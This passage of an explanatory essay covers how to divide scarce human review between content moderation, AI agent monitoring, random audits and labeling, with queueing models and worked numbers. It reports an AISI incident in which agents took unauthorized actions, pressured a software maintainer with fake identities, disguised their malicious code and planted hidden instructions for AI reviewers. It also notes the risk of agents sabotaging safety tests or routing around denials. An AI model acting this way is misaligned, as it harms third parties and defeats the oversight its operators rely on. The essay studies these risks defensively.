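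In the simulation described in the first section, type A posts are visible for 10,000 steps and half are harmful, so a review avoids a loss of about 5,000. With Lykouris and Weng's setting for *β*, about 0.007, the software admits an A post for review when no more than 35 are waiting. Type B posts are visible for 1,000 steps and 95% are harmful. If the software has this information, it removes them all at an average loss of 50, and it admits a B post for review only when no other B post is waiting.

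If the software starts without the rates, it uses the largest plausible loss for each type. Even then, it stops admitting B posts once eight are waiting. The line of A posts stays at 35 or more, which is why the simulated reviewer never got to B.

Lykouris and Weng's remedy is a separate queue for posts whose labels would be informative. A post can enter if the queue is empty and the software can't yet tell whether posts of that type do more harm left up or taken down. The reviewer reads a post in this queue before any other. Because the queue holds only one post, labeling can't use up the whole budget. They prefer this to reserving a fixed share of reviewers for labeling, which can waste reviewers' time when the flow of posts changes.

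The first label is so valuable in the simulation because it can change how the software handles about 38,000 B posts. Removing one of these posts instead of leaving it up saves 900 units. One label has a 95% chance of making the software switch to removing them, which would save about 34 million units, compared with 5,000 for reviewing an A post. After about 80 labels, the software's estimate is certain enough that it stops requesting more, and another B review is worth at most 50 units. A fixed division of hours would not reflect how the value of labeling a type can fall from enormous to negligible within a few dozen reviews.

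The label queue doesn't calculate these values, and couldn't, because the software can't detect at the start that it is wrong about B. It requests labels for any type it hasn't settled. By Lykouris and Weng's formula, for an evenly split type like A, where leaving posts up and taking them down are equally bad, it would need roughly two million labels before it stopped requesting more. That does little damage here because A posts are worth reviewing anyway, but a platform with many short-lived, evenly split types could waste a lot of reviews.

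### How the model compares with fixed rules

Lykouris and Weng measure each policy's excess loss over a benchmark that knows the harm rates and has the same number of reviewers. They first show that sending reviewers either no posts or every post does badly. For example, one post might arrive at each step while a reviewer finishes one every two steps on average. If the software decides everything, the platform loses the human review that half of the posts could have had. If every post joins the queue, the queue grows until posts lose their audience before a reviewer reaches them.

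In the worst case, a fixed threshold does as badly as having no reviewers, because all the posts that arrive might fall just outside it. The excess loss then grows in proportion to how long posts stay visible. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, it grows only with the square root of that time. If posts stay visible 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on excess loss rises about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth.

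Their simulation of fixed rules ran for 500,000 steps, with two types of post and a review team that was fully staffed four-fifths of the time and much smaller for the rest. On average, reviewers could handle about 63% of the posts. The rule's excess loss stayed close to zero. The rule did far better than policies that used no reviewers, reviewed everything or always reviewed the same type. It also beat a policy that adjusted to staffing and arrivals but ignored the length of the queue.

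In that test, the software was given the harm rates. A separate simulation tested the label queue, but compared it only with the version that never read a B post. We therefore don't know how the full method would compare with a sensible fixed threshold plus a few random labels. Both tests also used synthetic posts.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right and list imperfect reviewers as an open question. The assumption affects what a review is worth and what the software learns from it.

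If reviewers are right 80% of the time on every post, reviewing an A post avoids a loss of about 3,000 instead of 5,000. Reviewing a B post raises the average loss from 50 to 200, because the reviewer can overrule the software, which is right 95% of the time when it removes a B post. The admission rule would still send a B post to a person whenever no other post is waiting.

Bad labels can do more damage than bad verdicts because the software repeats the error. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers recognized harmful B posts at the same rate, they would label only about 13% of B posts harmful. The software would then leave B posts up, and each further label would increase its confidence in that decision.

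A better model would also let accuracy depend on how people work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats label accuracy as a result of the annotator's effort, which may drop when an AI assistant suggests the answer. On some test cases, the assistant's label is deliberately wrong, to check whether the annotator corrects it. A company could use such tests to estimate reviewers' accuracy on each type of case, and stop sending them the types on which the software is more accurate.

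### Four ways to spend 500 reviews

The invented company can compare plans for its 500 daily reviews by how much harm they catch and how much they reveal about the harm its monitor misses. The last column gives a 95% upper bound on the number of unflagged harmful sessions a day, against a true figure of 28. It assumes that the random reads find about three such sessions in the first plan and none in the last two, which are the likely results:

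| Daily plan | Harmful sessions recognized per day | Average wait to find an unflagged one | Upper bound after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random sessions | 0.4 | 9 days | about 65 |
| 472 flags, 28 reviews unused | 58 | Never | None |
| 472 flags and 28 random unflagged sessions | 58 | 159 days | about 440 |
| 450 flags and 50 random unflagged sessions | 55 | 89 days | about 250 |

Reviewers get by far the best estimate of harm by reading only random sessions, but they then let through nearly all the harm they could have stopped. They stop the most harm if they read only flagged sessions, though they never find the harmful sessions that look ordinary. Using the 28 spare reviews on random sessions is clearly better than leaving them unused, because it takes no reviews away from flagged sessions.

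The choice between the last two plans is harder. Moving another 22 reviews from flags to random sessions means recognizing about 80 fewer harmful sessions over 30 days, but it lowers the upper bound on missed sessions from 440 to 250 a day. That reduction could affect whether the company restricts its agents if it would do so unless it could rule out 300 missed sessions a day, but it doesn't help if the company would keep them running at either figure.

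The 22 extra random reads a day would also reveal a failing monitor sooner. If missed sessions rose tenfold, to 280 a day, reviewers would find the first one after about nine days on average with 50 random reads a day, and after about 16 days with 28. Those 22 reviews could instead go to labeling, which might make up for the reviews it used in 25 days if it worked as well as in the earlier example.

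The best plan can depend on which flags reviewers skip. The estimate of 80 lost sessions assumes that they skip flags at random. If they instead skip the 22 with the lowest scores, and these contain only one real case a day, the loss falls to 24 over the month. That makes the larger random sample much easier to justify.

If the agents improve until only ten sessions a day are harmful, the monitor will raise about 407 flags a day, leaving 93 spare reviews. Random reading then displaces no reviews of flagged sessions, but it is less informative relative to the risk. If it found no harmful sessions for 30 days, the upper bound would still be about 134 missed harmful sessions a day, while the true figure would be fewer than three.

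Leaving some of the budget unused might also help. Suppose reviewers who read only 400 sessions a day recognize 90% of the harmful ones instead of 80%. If they read the 400 highest-scoring flags and these include 70 of the 72 real ones, they will recognize 63, more than under any plan in the table. If they pick 400 flags at random, they will recognize only 55. Concentrating attention helps only when the monitor ranks cases well. Jarmak cites an experiment in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more covert misbehavior by agents than spreading oversight over every case, at the same false-alarm rate.

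### Reducing the need for review

All these plans take the number of cases as given. At the leading AI companies, hiring more reviewers would barely change the share of activity that people see. In the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. With ten times as many reviewers, staff would still read only one in 200.

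People also slow the agents down. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the same work would take about a fifth of the time, although some of the waiting is presumably for new instructions rather than approvals.

One response is to automate more of the review, as Meta is doing with moderation. This is most justified where people perform poorly, as Anthropic's testers did against its classifier. But AI reviewers can share the weaknesses of the agents they check. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent in charge of reviews could sabotage safety tests and influence the training of its successors. They expect competition to push companies to automate review anyway, because each remaining human step slows an otherwise automatic process.

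A company can also restrict what its agents can do. If an agent can't reach a live database, nobody needs to approve its database commands. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent delegating a task pass on only the permissions the task requires, but acknowledges that tight limits confine agents to narrow, procedural work. Users may also widen permissions to avoid interruptions. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) compares saving an "always allow" answer for one exact command, for every command that begins the same way, or for a whole tool. Broader approvals prevent more prompts but let through actions the user never considered. Joshi also wants such approvals stored where the agent can't edit them, so that it can't grant itself more.

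Making actions reversible reduces the need for review without forbidding anything. In the earlier example, where allowing a harmful action caused a loss of 50 units, review became worthwhile at a 0.8% probability of harm. If a backup cuts that loss to 5, the threshold rises to 8%, and actions with a probability of harm between 0.8% and 8% can go ahead without a person. This works only if somebody notices the harm in time to undo it, and a backup doesn't help with harms that can't be undone, such as a leaked password.

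Batching requests also saves time, because the developer has to recall what the agent is doing only once. Suppose that takes a minute, and judging each request takes 15 seconds. Twenty separate requests would take 25 minutes, while a batch of 20 would take six. Seeing the requests together may also help the developer notice a harmful combination of steps. But the agent has to wait for the batch or work on something else in the meantime, and a tired developer may approve all 20 at a glance.

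### A change that a person refused

An incident in July 2026 is a reason not to remove people from oversight too quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in ten of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

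In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

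AISI's own monitoring didn't stop this attempt. The activity began on July 25, and on July 28 a general security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the alert within minutes and shut down every run within an hour. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

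One refusal can't show how often people catch such changes, and successful attempts may never be discovered. The maintainer was also in a better position than most reviewers, because they knew the project and were judging code from strangers. A developer answering an agent's fiftieth request of the day has less reason to be suspicious.

The incident shows a risk in automated review too, because the agent also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow. An AI reviewer that followed them could approve the code it was supposed to check. The incident also supports tighter permissions, since an agent without open internet access could not have contacted the maintainer. AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access, set more specific limits on it and add monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

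*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that a company that automates most reviews should still leave some decisions to people, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. Their decisions would also supply fresh training data. The time people spend on these reviews may prevent little harm right away, so a company that counted only the problems caught immediately would cut that time first.

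### When nobody answers

An escalation doesn't protect anyone if the action goes ahead while the reviewer is asleep. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes checkpoints where an agent's work pauses until a person responds. Pausing is safe for most actions, but an agent that asks a question at midnight may do nothing until morning.

Joshi compares what programs that run AI agents can do when a person hasn't answered an approval request. A program can refuse the action after a time limit, which lets the agent move on but answers on the person's behalf. It can also wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. Four of the five programs whose behavior Joshi could observe waited without a limit. These are one developer's observations, and there is no record of which versions Joshi tested.

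Joshi recommends refusing at once when nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled overnight job, and telling the agent why. An agent that receives only the word "denied" may try another route to the same result. The program should also check for each task, not just once per conversation, whether someone is present, because a user who typed a message at noon may have left before an automatic follow-up starts in the evening.

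*ZeroGate* (2026) proposes controls for AI agents. When reviewers can't meet a deadline, the system could postpone a request with notice, reject it or pass it to someone else, but could never treat an expired request as approved. That is a sensible default for starting something new, but it is less helpful when stopping is also dangerous, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a company's records to another database. For such work, the company should decide beforehand how the agent can return to a safe state if no reviewer answers.

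### Limiting each reviewer's load

If reviewers regularly fail to answer in time, the company is probably sending them too much. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, approval becomes a formality, and people sign off on decisions they no longer understand.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on each reviewing institution's workload, based on its own records. For each type of task, the institution plots errors against daily workload and sets the cap below the point where errors start to rise. It then plants known errors to check whether performance later declines. The point where errors start to rise may be hard to find in AI oversight, where many errors are never discovered, so planted errors would have to provide much of the evidence.

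A cap on daily reviews protects the reviewer, but the flags above it accumulate. If the invented company's monitor raised 600 flags a day and its staff stopped at 500, the backlog would reach 3,000 after 30 days, or six full days of work. Reordering the queue would not shrink the backlog. As *ZeroGate* argues, the company would have to admit fewer cases or add capacity.

The cap also has to allow for busy days. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated review workloads on several datasets. On one, an average of 46% of cases needed review, but the workload exceeded a 50% limit in 40.8% of periods. Even if the invented company's flags arrived independently, an average of 472 a day would mean more than 500 on about one day in ten. Real flags often come in bursts, because one faulty update can cause the same problem in many sessions at once. The company could keep some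 reviewers on labeling or random audits, which can wait a day, and move them to flags and escalations when a burst arrives.
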